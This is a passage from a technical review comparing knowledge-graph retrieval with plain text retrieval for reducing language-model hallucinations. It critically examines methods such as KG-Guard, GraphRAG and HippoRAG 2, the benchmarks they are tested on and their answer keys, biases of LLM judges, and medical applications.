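| TRUE | 61.3 / 72.4 | 61.8 / 71.7 | 72.6 / 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 / 79.2 | 75.6 / 78.1 | 79.0 / 79.6 |

Splitting summaries into triples improved results by 6.2 points on average, but hardly at all on QAGS-X, where summaries average 18 words and there is little to split. A companion method, GraphCorrect, rewrites the failed triples. It fixed 54% to 70% of the flagged summaries, as judged only by the same detectors that had flagged them. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) describes a later extension, GraphEval+, which also extracts triples from the source text and compares each claim only with its closest matches.

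*Knowledge-Aware Self-Correction in Language Models via Structured Memory Graphs* (Saha, July 2025) reports a much smaller experiment. Saha gave 20 prompts to DistilGPT-2, a tiny and outdated model, and compared its output with a hand-written graph. Seven outputs were wrong, and the program corrected all seven.

The seven successes show very little, because the prompts contained the falsehoods, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in London, and the model repeated them. The graph already held the right answers. Even if the errors had been randomly sampled, a true success rate of about 60% could plausibly produce seven successes in a row.

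When Saha removed a quarter of the triples from the graph, the program left errors about the missing facts uncorrected. It also "corrected" the true statement that the Statue of Liberty is in NYC, because the graph had only "New York City". It changed Mount Everest's location from India to Nepal. The mountain is on the border between Nepal and China, so the same rule would presumably reject "Mount Everest is in China".

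### KG-Guard

KG-Guard, from June 2026, skips the step of turning claims into triples. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, trained a graph neural network to judge each entity that a model gives as an answer:

1. Each node in the retrieved subgraph gets a vector for its name, with marks for entities in the question and entities in the answer.
2. The program adds a node for the question and links it to the entities that the question mentions.
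3. The network updates the nodes' vectors.
4. A classifier uses the answer's vector and the question's vector to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong.

The network could learn that simvastatin's links to clarithromycin through CYP3A4 fit the question better than pravastatin's link to "statin". But it outputs only a probability, so an auditor can't see which claim in the answer is wrong.

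In the main test, Llama-4-Scout answered questions from WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG, a Polish set based on Wikidata. An answer counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the answer key, so faults in the keys affect these scores too. The table gives F1 for detecting wrong answers:

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| KG-Guard's classifier, given only the question | 70.8 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
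| Fine-tuned text model (RoBERTa) | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Ten repeated answers compared (SelfCheckGPT) | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Flag every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

The result on WebQSP is impressive. The results on the other two datasets are less so, because about 72% of the answers in them were wrong, and flagging every answer as wrong would already give an F1 of 83.5. F1 understates the gain on CWQ, though, where KG-Guard classified 83.5% of answers correctly, compared with 72% for flagging everything. The version given only the question also did fairly well, so some of KG-Guard's performance probably comes from recognising hard questions.

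KG-Guard's lead over GPT-5-mini depends on the system that produced the answers. When Sawczyn and colleagues used G-Retriever instead, GPT-5-mini scored higher on all three sets, including WebQSP, where it scored 85.9 and KG-Guard scored 77.4. KG-Guard needs far less compute to run, since it has about 358 million parameters and makes no calls to a language model. However, the researchers trained a separate detector for each answering system, and each detector needs answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

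Sending the flagged answers back to Llama-4-Scout for up to five revisions raised exact match from 42.8% to 60.4% on WebQSP, from 51.1% to 68.8% on CWQ and from 45.3% to 62.3% on PUGG. Most of the gain came in the first round. The model revises with the same subgraph, so it can't recover an answer that retrieval missed.

### Testing whether an answer follows from the graph

Jwa, Oh and colleagues (November 2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, check whether the graph's facts together produce an answer. For WebQSP and CWQ, the check works like this:

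1. The program finds the 10 or 20 training questions most similar to the new one. Each votes for the chain of relations that answered it, and closer matches get more weight.
2. The program follows the winning chain from the entity in the question. Whatever it reaches is the derived answer.
3. The check passes if the chain has enough of the vote (60% for WebQSP and 80% for CWQ) and some result meets the question's other conditions.

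For the drug question, a vote among similar questions about other drugs might select the relation "inhibits" followed by "metabolised by" in reverse, with the condition that the result is a statin. The derived answer would be simvastatin.

The main figures describe these derived answers and not text that a language model wrote. An answer is exactly right only if it contains every correct entity and no others:

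| Questions | WebQSP, passed (%) | WebQSP, passed answers exactly right (%) | CWQ, passed (%) | CWQ, passed answers exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test questions | 45.6 | 78.7 | 11.8 | 52.0 |
| Testable questions only | 48.5 | 84.1 | 17.9 | 61.1 |
| Held-out questions, one derived answer required | 17.6 | 89.8 | 4.9 | 95.9 |

A question was testable if the graph contained a correct answer and the question didn't depend on a date, number or ordering, which these graphs leave out. That was true of 86.1% of WebQSP questions but only 55.7% of CWQ questions. Even among the testable CWQ questions, almost two in five answers that passed the check were wrong.

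A pass shows only that the program could follow a chain to an answer, and the chain may be the wrong one. Of the 158 wrong answers that passed on WebQSP, 55 came from a wrong chain. Many of the others ignored a condition in the question and so included too many entities. Passed answers were right 87.0% of the time when the chain had one relation, but 60.7% when it had two. Only four answers passed on questions whose chain never appeared in training, and all four were wrong. In technical fields with few example questions, the chain a question needs would often be missing from training.

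The last row of the table also requires the chain to lead to exactly one entity. Jwa and colleagues fixed this rule before testing it on the held-out questions, which makes the high precision more credible, but that precision is based on only 88 answers for WebQSP and 73 for CWQ. The rule also seems to select easy questions. On the WebQSP test questions that met it, the derived answer was right 91.3% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning was right 90.6% of the time.

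The researchers also used the check to decide whether to return a language model's own answer. On WebQSP, this lowered the share of wrong answers from 36–55%, depending on the model, to 18–38%. On CWQ, the share fell from 62–85% to 40–75%. However, the check discards most of the answers, and many of those it keeps are still wrong.

The facts along the chain also make a short prompt. On WebQSP, seven open models averaged 54.1% exact match with these facts and 43.9% with SubgraphRAG's 100 facts, which took about five times as many tokens. On CWQ the averages were nearly equal, at 27.3% and 27.0%. GPT-5 with reasoning scored higher on CWQ with SubgraphRAG's facts (51.2%) than with the chain's (43.6%), so a stronger model may make better use of a longer list. Most of the gain on WebQSP depended on training questions that people had labelled with the right chains.

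### What the check misses

Jwa and colleagues deleted one fact from the chain in each WebQSP prompt. In 41.5% of cases no answer remained, and the check correctly failed every time. In 52.4% of cases some of the answers remained, and the check passed whenever it had passed before the deletion. It can therefore approve an incomplete answer, such as a list of interacting drugs with one missing.

False facts are harder to catch. When the researchers put a wrong entity into a fact needed for the answer before the program searched the graph, 43.1% of the affected WebQSP questions got a wrong answer that no check detected.

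A second check looks for conflicting facts. If one triple makes Ann the parent of Beth and another makes them sisters, at least one is wrong. This check caught 83 to 100% of the contradictions that the researchers added to prompts. It usually works on a fact only if a second path joins the same two entities, and most of the added contradictions created such a path. In ordinary prompts for WebQSP and CWQ, only 2.5% of the facts between named entities had a second path. Among those, the check flagged 27.6% of the facts not confirmed as errors. It did no better than chance on errors already in Freebase.

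A second path can make a false fact look normal. Suppose a graph wrongly records that CYP3A4 metabolises pravastatin. Another path connects pravastatin to CYP3A4 through "statin" and simvastatin, and where drugs in a class often share an enzyme, the false triple fits the pattern. Jwa and colleagues recommend telling users that an answer that passes the check follows from the predicted relations, rather than calling it verified.

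### Long answers and uncertain claims

Most of these tests involve short answers. A long answer can mix true claims, false claims, opinions and claims that the graph doesn't cover. *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* (Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, 2026) gives the example of a reply that lists several uses for microwave ovens and then calls the microwave the best kitchen appliance. A program can check the uses against the graph's triples, but it can't check the opinion this way.

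Combining the results for separate claims is also difficult. GraphEval flags a whole text if any claim fails, so longer answers are more likely to be flagged wrongly. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of each other, it will flag 64% of entirely true answers with 20 claims. FactScore instead estimates the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, but an answer with 19 supported claims and one dangerously wrong dose would still score 95%. Dolci and colleagues prefer detailed scores in general, but think a single verdict may suit critical uses such as medical diagnosis.

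One paper describes FLEEK, which labels each claim as supported, unsupported or questionable, as the most notable existing system for long text, but FLEEK doesn't deal with gaps in the graph. The paper proposes a framework that would first decide whether a text needs fact-checking at all. It would leave fiction alone and check political opinions for bias instead. For other texts, it would look up each factual claim in several graphs, correct unsupported claims, and warn the user about those it can't verify. Nobody has tested the full framework, and searching several large graphs for every claim could be slow.

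For unverifiable claims, Dolci and colleagues also suggest a plausibility score based on how similar a claim is to facts in the graph. The score could mislead users in the cases where they need help. "Lovastatin is metabolised by CYP3A4" is true and "pravastatin is metabolised by CYP3A4" is false, but both are missing from the drug graph and closely resemble the triple about simvastatin. A warning that the graph has no evidence would be accurate for either claim, while a high plausibility score would make the false one more convincing.

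## Graph retrieval compared with plain text retrieval

A graph is worth building only if it produces better answers than plain text retrieval. Fan and colleagues compared the two using a different collection of documents for each. Two larger studies used the same documents for every method, which makes it easier to tell what the graph adds.

### One set of documents, one answering model

In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared plain text retrieval with six other methods, and they updated the study for the KDD conference in August 2026. They used GPT-4o-mini to build the graphs. For each question, they saved the evidence each method retrieved and passed it to the same answering program, which ran on Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024.

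Two of the methods retrieve triples, either alone or with the text they came from. Two more are the search modes of Microsoft's GraphRAG. Local search fetches the entities that match the question, along with their links and nearby cluster summaries, while global search uses only the high-level summaries. The others are HippoRAG 2 and RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries instead of a graph of entities.

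These are the F1 scores with the 8B model on Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, and on the multi-hop HotpotQA:

| Method | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text retrieval | 64.78 | 60.04 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.03 | 63.01 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.01 | 61.66 |
| RAPTOR | 60.04 | 61.31 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.48 | 45.16 |
| Triples with their source text | 50.27 | 42.60 |
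| Triples alone | 34.28 | 25.02 |

The best graph method scored three points higher than plain text retrieval on HotpotQA, but every graph method scored lower than plain text on Natural Questions. The best and worst graph methods differed by 38 points on HotpotQA, so the choice of graph method matters far more than the choice between a graph and text.

Triples alone did badly partly because the graph contained only 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA. Retrieval then missed some of these, so the retrieved triples contained the answer for 39.2% of questions, compared with 88.6% for plain text.

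Whether the prompt contained the answer doesn't explain the other scores in the table, though. Global search also retrieved the answer for 88.6% of HotpotQA questions, but scored 15 points lower than plain text. Local search retrieved it for only 42.2% of Natural Questions and still scored 63.01. The most likely explanation is that Llama could answer many of the questions without retrieval, since both datasets draw on Wikipedia. If so, these F1 scores understate the differences between retrieval methods.

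NovelQA is a set of questions about novels, which should be less familiar to language models. Plain text retrieval and RAPTOR both scored 57.12% on it, HippoRAG 2 scored 56.54%, and local search scored 53.03%. On its multi-hop questions, all four methods scored within 1.2 points of each other.

### Unanswerable questions

The most informative results come from MultiHop-RAG, a set of 2,556 questions about news articles. The articles don't contain the answers to 301 of them, so the model should abstain on those. The table gives the 8B model's results. The middle column follows from the published scores and the number of questions of each type:

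| Method | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) | Correct on answerable questions (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples alone | 98.67 | 33.6 | 41.24 |
| Triples with their source text | 97.34 | 42.0 | 48.51 |
| Plain text retrieval | 96.01 | 63.1 | 67.02 |
| RAPTOR | 90.03 | 65.9 | 68.78 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 85.71 | 68.2 | 70.27 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 80.07 | 67.5 | 69.01 |
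| GraphRAG, global search | 19.27 | 70.4 | 64.40 |

The methods that abstained most often on unanswerable questions nearly always did worst on answerable ones. Triples alone had the highest abstention rate on unanswerable questions, but a retriever that returned nothing could score 100% on that measure and still have an overall accuracy of 11.8%.

Han and colleagues don't report how often the model declined questions that it could have answered. The scores on questions about the order of events suggest that it did so often. Most of these questions call for a word such as "yes", "no", "before" or "after", so guessing should get about half of them right. Plain text retrieval scored 30.7% and triples alone 18.7%. A model that finds only one of the two articles it needs may well say that it lacks the information, and that answer is marked wrong even though it is true.

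Global search, by contrast, got the highest share of answerable questions right, but it also answered about four in five of the unanswerable ones. Summaries of whole clusters probably contain something related to almost any question about the news but leave out the details that would show a particular fact is missing.

Compared with plain text retrieval, global search answered 164 more questions correctly but invented answers to 231 more unanswerable questions. HippoRAG 2 had a much better ratio, with 114 more correct answers and 31 more invented ones. Leaving aside wrong answers to answerable questions, HippoRAG 2 is better than plain text retrieval unless an invented answer does more harm than three or four correct ones do good, which could easily be true in medicine.

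A better graph can also make a model abstain less often on unanswerable questions. When GPT-4o built the graph for local search instead of GPT-4o-mini, the 70B model's overall accuracy rose from 71.17% to 75.08%, but it abstained on 81.06% of unanswerable questions, down from 88.70%. The 8B model's abstention rate fell from 80.07% to 70.43%, and its overall accuracy didn't improve.

### The effect of a longer prompt

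Local search also put far more text in the prompt than plain retrieval did, 9,770 tokens on average compared with 3,631. Han and colleagues therefore ran plain retrieval again with enough extra passages to match. These are the results for the 70B model on MultiHop-RAG, where "inference" questions ask the model to identify something from clues in several articles:

| Method | Inference (%) | Comparison (%) | Order of events (%) | Unanswerable (%) | Overall (%) |
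|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 94.85 | 56.31 | 25.73 | 91.36 | 65.77 |
| Plain text, longer prompt | 95.96 | 59.58 | 43.74 | 88.70 | 71.01 |
| Local search | 92.03 | 60.16 | 49.06 | 88.70 | 71.17 |
| Local search, graph built by GPT-4o | 93.63 | 66.59 | 58.49 | 81.06 | 75.08 |

The longer prompt reduced the graph's overall advantage from 5.4 points to 0.16. The graph was still better for the order of events and worse for inference, so its effect wasn't only due to prompt length. The graph that GPT-4o built kept a four-point lead, but the study doesn't report how long that graph's prompts were. Many other comparisons don't control for the graph method's longer prompts, so they probably overstate its advantage.

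Plain text retrieval and graph retrieval also lead to correct answers on different questions. With the 8B model, 13.6% of MultiHop-RAG questions were answered correctly only with local search and 11.6% only with plain text. Putting both kinds of evidence in the prompt improved on the best single method by 6.4% with the 70B model, while having a language model choose one method for each question improved on it by only 1.1%. The 6.4% gain needs the same caution as before, because including both kinds of evidence makes the prompt longer.

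### GraphRAG-Bench

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* that datasets like HotpotQA are too simple to show what a graph can do. Their benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, has 4,076 questions about little-known pre-twentieth-century novels and US cancer treatment guidelines. The medical questions in the LinearRAG results come from this benchmark.

There are four tasks of increasing difficulty. Fact retrieval needs one or two facts, complex reasoning needs a chain of them, summarising needs a broader set, and creative writing might ask for a scene retold as a newspaper article. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The accuracy score is

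```
accuracy = 0.75 × factual correctness + 0.25 × semantic similarity
```

Factual correctness drops when an answer leaves out a statement that is in the reference answer or adds one that isn't. Semantic similarity compares the vectors of the two answers, so a wrong answer on the right subject still gets a partial score.

In this table, "reranked" means that a second model reordered the retrieved passages:

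| Task | Collection | Plain text, reranked (%) | HippoRAG 2 (%) | GraphRAG, local search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | Novels | 60.92 | 60.14 | 49.29 |
| Fact retrieval | Medical | 64.73 | 66.28 | 38.63 |
| Complex reasoning | Novels | 42.93 | 53.38 | 50.93 |
| Complex reasoning | Medical | 58.64 | 61.98 | 47.04 |
| Summarising | Novels | 51.30 | 64.10 | 64.40 |
| Summarising | Medical | 65.75 | 63.08 | 41.87 |
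| Creative writing | Novels | 38.26 | 48.28 | 39.10 |
| Creative writing | Medical | 60.61 | 68.05 | 53.11 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that graphs have a clear advantage on complex tasks. The results on novels support this, as eight of the 11 systems other than plain retrieval beat reranked text on complex reasoning. But the conclusion fits the medical questions poorly, since only three systems beat reranked text there and Microsoft's GraphRAG scored more than 11 points below plain text.

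HippoRAG 2 found 77.0% of the necessary evidence for the complex medical questions, compared with 86.5% for plain text retrieval, so better retrieval doesn't explain its lead on those questions. For complex questions about the novels, the original HippoRAG found 87.9% of the evidence, more than either HippoRAG 2 or plain text retrieval, but scored only 38.52%.

Some of the lead may come from how the systems write their answers. Each used its own default generation method, whereas Han's team used a single program for all of them. HippoRAG 2's answers to complex medical questions overlapped much more with the wording of the reference answers (36.97 on ROUGE-L, compared with 15.57 for plain text), but its medical summaries covered only 46.1% of the relevant evidence, compared with 78.5% for plain text. Short answers would fit this pattern, because they include fewer statements that aren't in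 the reference. It's hard to know how much of the gap comes from the graph until someone repeats the test with one answering prompt.

The questions may favour graphs too. GPT-4.1 turned the documents into structured facts first, and the questions came from chains of those facts.

On GraphRAG-Bench's medical questions, HippoRAG 2's average lead over plain text retrieval grew from 0.95 points with a 3B Qwen2.5 model to 4.81 points with a 14B one. This is the opposite of the trend in the RAGSearch comparison.

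Another of the benchmark's claims seems to rest on a copying error. Xiang and colleagues report that plain text retrieval's accuracy on complex questions about novels fell from 58.64% to 43.20% as the collection grew from 56,000 to 1.1 million tokens, while HippoRAG 2's stayed steady. But all four plain text retrieval scores for the smallest collection are identical to the medical scores above. If the correct figure is 42.93%, the method's score on novels in the main test, its accuracy hardly changed as the collection grew.

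### Faithfulness on creative tasks only

GraphRAG-Bench measured faithfulness only for creative writing. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. The benchmark's accuracy scores for the other tasks don't show whether an answer invented a statement or omitted one. It therefore offers no direct evidence that graphs reduce hallucination in factual answers, which is the main concern in technical fields.

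The creative results are inconsistent as well:

| Method | Novels, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Medical, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Medical, Qwen2.5-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, reranked | 49.21 | 36.74 | 53.84 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 49.84 | 58.78 | 39.33 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 55.44 | 32.65 | 33.39 |
| LightRAG | 57.28 | 78.76 | 70.84 |
| RAPTOR | 70.85 | 59.98 | 49.91 |

HippoRAG 2 scored 22 points higher than plain text retrieval on faithfulness in the medical tasks with GPT-4o-mini, but 14.5 points lower with Qwen. The paper's discussion calls RAPTOR the most faithful system on the novels, but its tables show higher scores for the original HippoRAG (71.53%) and GraphRAG's global search (75.15%).

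LightRAG and global search retrieve very large amounts of text, and a claim is more likely to have support somewhere in 100,000 tokens than in 1,000. A high score may therefore reflect the size of the prompt as much as how closely the model follows the retrieved text. Creative tasks also require some invention, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault.

### What a graph costs

A team pays to build the index once, and again whenever the documents change, but pays for the prompt with every question. Xiang and colleagues measured the first on one novel of about 56,000 tokens, and the second as an average over the questions about novels:

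| System | Tokens to build the index | Time to build (seconds) | Prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Not reported | Not reported | 879 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 329,993 | 97 | 1,008 |
| RAPTOR | 115,541 | 135 | 3,441 |
| HippoRAG | 177,961 | 77 | 7,208 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 654,673 | 292 | 38,707 |
| LightRAG | 474,172 | 710 | 100,832 |

In the paper's tables, global search averaged 331,375 tokens per question. The paper's discussion gives much lower figures, up to about 40,000 tokens for global search and 10,000 for LightRAG. The tables may count every call that goes into an answer, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even the lower figures are 45 and 11 times what plain text retrieval uses.

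HippoRAG 2's final prompt is almost as short as that of plain text retrieval, but HippoRAG 2 also calls a language model during retrieval. Han and colleagues counted the tokens used in those calls on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Retrieval used 11.3 million tokens, more than twice the 4.72 million used to write the answers. In total, HippoRAG 2 used 3.5 times as many tokens as plain text retrieval and scored 0.525 overall, compared with 0.511 for plain text.

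On LongBench-v2, which tests reasoning over long documents, HippoRAG 2 used 220.6 million tokens and plain text retrieval used 32.9 million. Nearly all of the tokens in plain text retrieval went to computing vectors, which takes much less computation than running a large language model. HippoRAG 2 scored higher on questions that needed several documents (40.3 compared with 35.1) but lower on questions that needed one (33.8 compared with 37.5).

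Time follows a similar pattern. For the MultiHop-RAG articles, Han and colleagues took 135 seconds to index the plain text, 5,560 seconds to build Microsoft's GraphRAG and 7,702 seconds to build the simpler graph of triples. Searching took 1,724 seconds in all for plain text, 1,249 for Microsoft's GraphRAG and 14,434 for the triples. The triples took longest to search because a language model helps with the search.

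Developers can cut some of this waste. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, reduced token use by 19 to 53% with a few simple changes. They listed all the relations between two entities together instead of repeating both names in every triple, removed duplicates that built up over several searches, and had the model send several searches at once. They tested nine text, graph and agent set-ups on a medical graph of 8.1 million relations.

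They also used some of the saved tokens to retrieve more evidence, but the answers did not improve in proportion. Retrieval scores therefore exaggerate the benefit of advanced methods. One of their text-only set-ups writes each entity's direct links into that entity's document, so that ordinary text retrieval can find them without searching a graph. This set-up would be a useful baseline for anyone considering a graph.

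### Faults in the question sets

Many of the figures for graph search, trained agents and answer checking come from the question sets WebQSP and CWQ. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 such sets by hand for *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025). They judged only 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP answers correct, and 49.33% of 300 from CWQ. The average across all the sets was 57%. With 100 questions, the WebQSP figure could be off by about ten points either way, but even at 62%, more than a third of the answers would be wrong.

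Some of the reference answers are wrong, such as "2005" for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others are out of date, such as the one naming Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, an office he left in 2016. Some list only one of several right answers, and some questions are too vague to have a right answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living.

An outdated answer key favors systems that read the graph it was written from. A model that names Peru's current president from memory gets no credit, while a system that reads the old copy of Freebase used to write the key gets credit for naming a former one. Comparing a model with and without a graph on WebQSP and CWQ therefore probably overstates what the graph adds. A system that scores above 90% on WebQSP reproduces the key very well, but it isn't necessarily right 90% of the time.

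A benchmark with accurate answers can still be a poor test of retrieval. In the audit, 98.67% of FreeBaseQA's answers were correct, but GPT-4o answered 90.39% of its questions correctly without a graph, which leaves little room for retrieval to improve the score.

Zhang and colleagues then built a new set from Wikidata, KGQAGen-10k, and found 96.3% of a sample of 300 to be correct. A second model checked whether answers that differed from the key meant the same thing:

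| System | Exact match (%) | Same meaning accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.29 | 54.21 |
| GPT-4o with Think-on-Graph | 49.65 | 59.89 |
| GPT-4o with Plan-on-Graph | 50.67 | 60.18 |
| GPT-4o with the right subgraph supplied | 82.46 | 84.89 |

Graph search raised GPT-4o's score about six points above what it got without retrieval, and perfect retrieval would have raised it by 31. Accepting differently worded answers raised the score by nine points, more than graph search did. The test did not include plain text retrieval.

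The graph supplied with a question set can also make the questions easier. PathQuestion and its companion, PathQuestion-Large, were each released with two graphs, a large one and a small one filtered from it to suit the questions. In *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) replaced the small graph with the large one and kept the questions and reference answers the same. For PathQuestion, this increased the graph from 3,377 triples to 375,444.

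| System | Question set | Small graph (% correct) | Large graph (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | PathQuestion | 63.9 | 31.4 |
| Random walk | PathQuestion | 17.5 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | PathQuestion-Large | 81.2 | 30.5 |
| Random walk | PathQuestion-Large | 54.1 | 7.8 |

A program that followed links at random answered more than half of the PathQuestion-Large questions correctly on the small graph. In a third of that set's original records, the entity named in the question is also an accepted answer, so a system can be marked correct for returning the entity it started from. The PathQuestion item "who is the child of shah_shuja's parent?" has the same flaw, since its reference answer is Shah Shuja.

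The large graph also contains his brothers, who are equally good answers but aren't counted as correct. Accepting every answer that follows from the intended relations raised Qwen's score on PathQuestion from 31.4% to 47.8%, still well below 63.9%. A company's graph will look more like the large one, so scores on a filtered graph poorly predict how a system will perform there.

### When a model is the judge

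Broad questions have no short reference answer to check against, so researchers often have a language model choose the better of two answers. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, identify three biases in this method. The model tends to choose the answer it sees first, it tends to choose the longer answer, and its choice can change from one run to the next. When they compared LightRAG with itself, the win rates of the two positions differed by more than 30 percentage points.

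LightRAG had beaten plain text retrieval by 72% to 28% under the usual procedure, which always placed LightRAG's answers first. Its answers were also usually longer. When Zeng's team judged each pair in both orders, evened out the lengths and repeated the test several times, plain text came out slightly ahead. The team evened out the lengths by extending the shorter answer, which could change its quality, so it is less certain that plain text is better than that LightRAG's lead disappeared.

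They also found that many questions in earlier tests had little to do with the documents. For example, one question generated for a Harry Potter novel was about which quantitative methods could predict box office success.

Newer judges have the same bias in a milder form. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 compare summaries of meetings from plain text and from Microsoft's GraphRAG. The table gives the share of comparisons that GraphRAG won in each of the two orders:

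| GraphRAG mode | Criterion | GPT-4o, each order (%) | GPT-5.4, each order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Comprehensiveness | 97 / 12 | 44 / 12 |
| Global search | Comprehensiveness | 59 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Global search | Diversity | 91 / 91 | 59 / 56 |

With GPT-4o as judge, local search could look far better or far worse than plain text retrieval depending only on the order of the answers. The researchers conclude that global search produces more diverse summaries with either judge. GPT-5.4's judgments barely support this, since it preferred global search for diversity only slightly more than half the time. Both judges found plain text retrieval more comprehensive than global search.

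The order of the answers still affects the verdicts of other recent models. *WARP* (2026) tested five judges on text retrieved without graphs and counted a tie whenever a judge changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. Ties made up 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts and up to 71% of DeepSeek v3.2's, though some of those answer pairs may have been equally good. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the same rule for ties with GPT-5.1 and checks 50 questions with a judge from another company, which is a sensible minimum for any such comparison.

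### Frontier models and whole documents in the prompt

Very few published comparisons of graph and text retrieval use frontier models to write the answers. The main results above come from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.4 appears only as a judge. A graph might help stronger models less, because they can combine facts from separate passages without it, or more, because they can use it better.

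Few tests compare graph retrieval with the simplest alternative, which is to put the whole document in the prompt. For a small collection, this can use fewer tokens than a graph. Microsoft's GraphRAG used almost 12 times as many tokens to index the 56,000-token novel as a model would use to read it once. Counting only the index and the final prompts, GraphRAG's local search would need about 38 questions before it used fewer tokens in total than including the whole novel each time. HippoRAG 2 would need about six, and LightRAG never would use fewer, because its average prompt is longer than the novel. Neither of the two large studies measured accuracy with the whole novel in the prompt.

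*GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) compares graph retrieval with putting a diagram's entire source file in the prompt, using diagrams of pipes and instruments in industrial plants. With the best of four graph methods, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 on accuracy at a cost of $0.033. With the entire file, it scored 0.81 at a cost of $0.465, about 14 times as much. The other three graph methods cost even less but were less accurate than the entire file, scoring between 0.69 and 0.72.

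## Evidence from medicine and biology

Researchers have tested language models with knowledge graphs most often in medicine, partly because large medical graphs already existed. SPOKE, a graph from the University of California, San Francisco, combines 41 databases of genes, drugs, diseases and other biomedical concepts. It has 42 million nodes and 160 million links, and most of its facts come from systematic experiments rather than text mining. Smaller graphs cover single conditions such as myopia and hepatitis B, according to the survey *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026).

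Medical names are also ambiguous, so it helps to give each thing one node. For example, *eGoT* (Sanda, Gyori and colleagues, 2026) points out that "systemic lupus erythematosus", "lupus" and "SLE" are the same disease. A wrong dose or a mistake about a drug interaction can also threaten a patient's life, as *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) warns.

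Most medical studies compare a model given a knowledge graph to the same model answering from memory. This shows whether outside facts help, but not whether they need to come from a graph.

### Graphs compared with no retrieval

The best-known early result comes from Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*. Their system, KG-RAG, works like this:

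1. GPT-3.5 picks out the diseases named in the question, and a program matches each one to the SPOKE disease node with the most similar vector.
2. The program fetches the node's neighbours. It leaves out treatments that haven't reached phase 3 trials and gene links that come only from text mining.
3. It turns each triple into a sentence and keeps those most similar to the question.
4. It gives the model up to 150 of these sentences, along with their sources.

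KG-RAG searches only one hop from each disease, so it mainly tests fact lookup rather than reasoning across chains of facts. On the questions used to tune the system, the average overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.67 for questions about one disease and 0.40 for questions about two, where 1 is a perfect match.

Soman and colleagues then tested three models on 311 true/false questions and 306 multiple-choice questions with five options each:

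| Model | True/false, alone (%) | True/false, with SPOKE (%) | Multiple choice, alone (%) | Multiple choice, with SPOKE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 89 | 94 | 31 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 95 | 63 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 95 | 68 | 74 |

The weakest model gained the most on the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 gained the least. With the graph, GPT-4 scored five points lower than GPT-3.5. The researchers call this gap significant, but they tested it by treating 1,000 random resamples of the same questions as independent data. With only 306 questions, a five-point gap could be due to chance.

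KG-RAG's tolerance for different spellings is more impressive. On 100 questions about links between diseases and genes, it retrieved the right facts 97% of the time, compared with 75% for a system in which the model wrote Cypher queries. When the researchers put the names in lower case, KG-RAG still scored 97%, but the query system scored zero because its queries needed an exact match. KG-RAG also used less than half as many tokens. This is a good argument for matching names by vector, but both systems used SPOKE, and the study didn't compare them with retrieval from text passages.

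Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, query 61 biomedical sources instead of building one big graph. Their system, BTE-RAG, sends the queries through a service called BioThings Explorer, which returns the results as triples. They based most of their questions on DrugMechDB, a set of 5,666 expert-checked pathways that explain how drugs treat diseases.

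One type of question is which gene matters most in how a given drug treats a given disease. The program looks up the genes linked to the drug and, separately, those linked to the disease. The model then has to pick the gene that connects the drug to the disease. This is a two-hop question, and the program approaches it from both ends.

The table gives the results from January 2026 for two models released in 2024. A "close match" is an answer whose vector has a similarity of at least 0.90 to that of the reference answer:

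| Question | Measure | GPT-4o-mini, alone / with BTE-RAG (%) | GPT-4o, alone / with BTE-RAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which gene is related to this disease? | Correct | 33 / 77 | 56 / 80 |
| Through which gene does this drug treat this disease? (798 questions) | Correct | 51.0 / 75.8 | 69.8 / 78.6 |
| Which biochemical does this drug affect? (201) | Close match | 13.9 / 25.4 | 14.9 / 26.4 |
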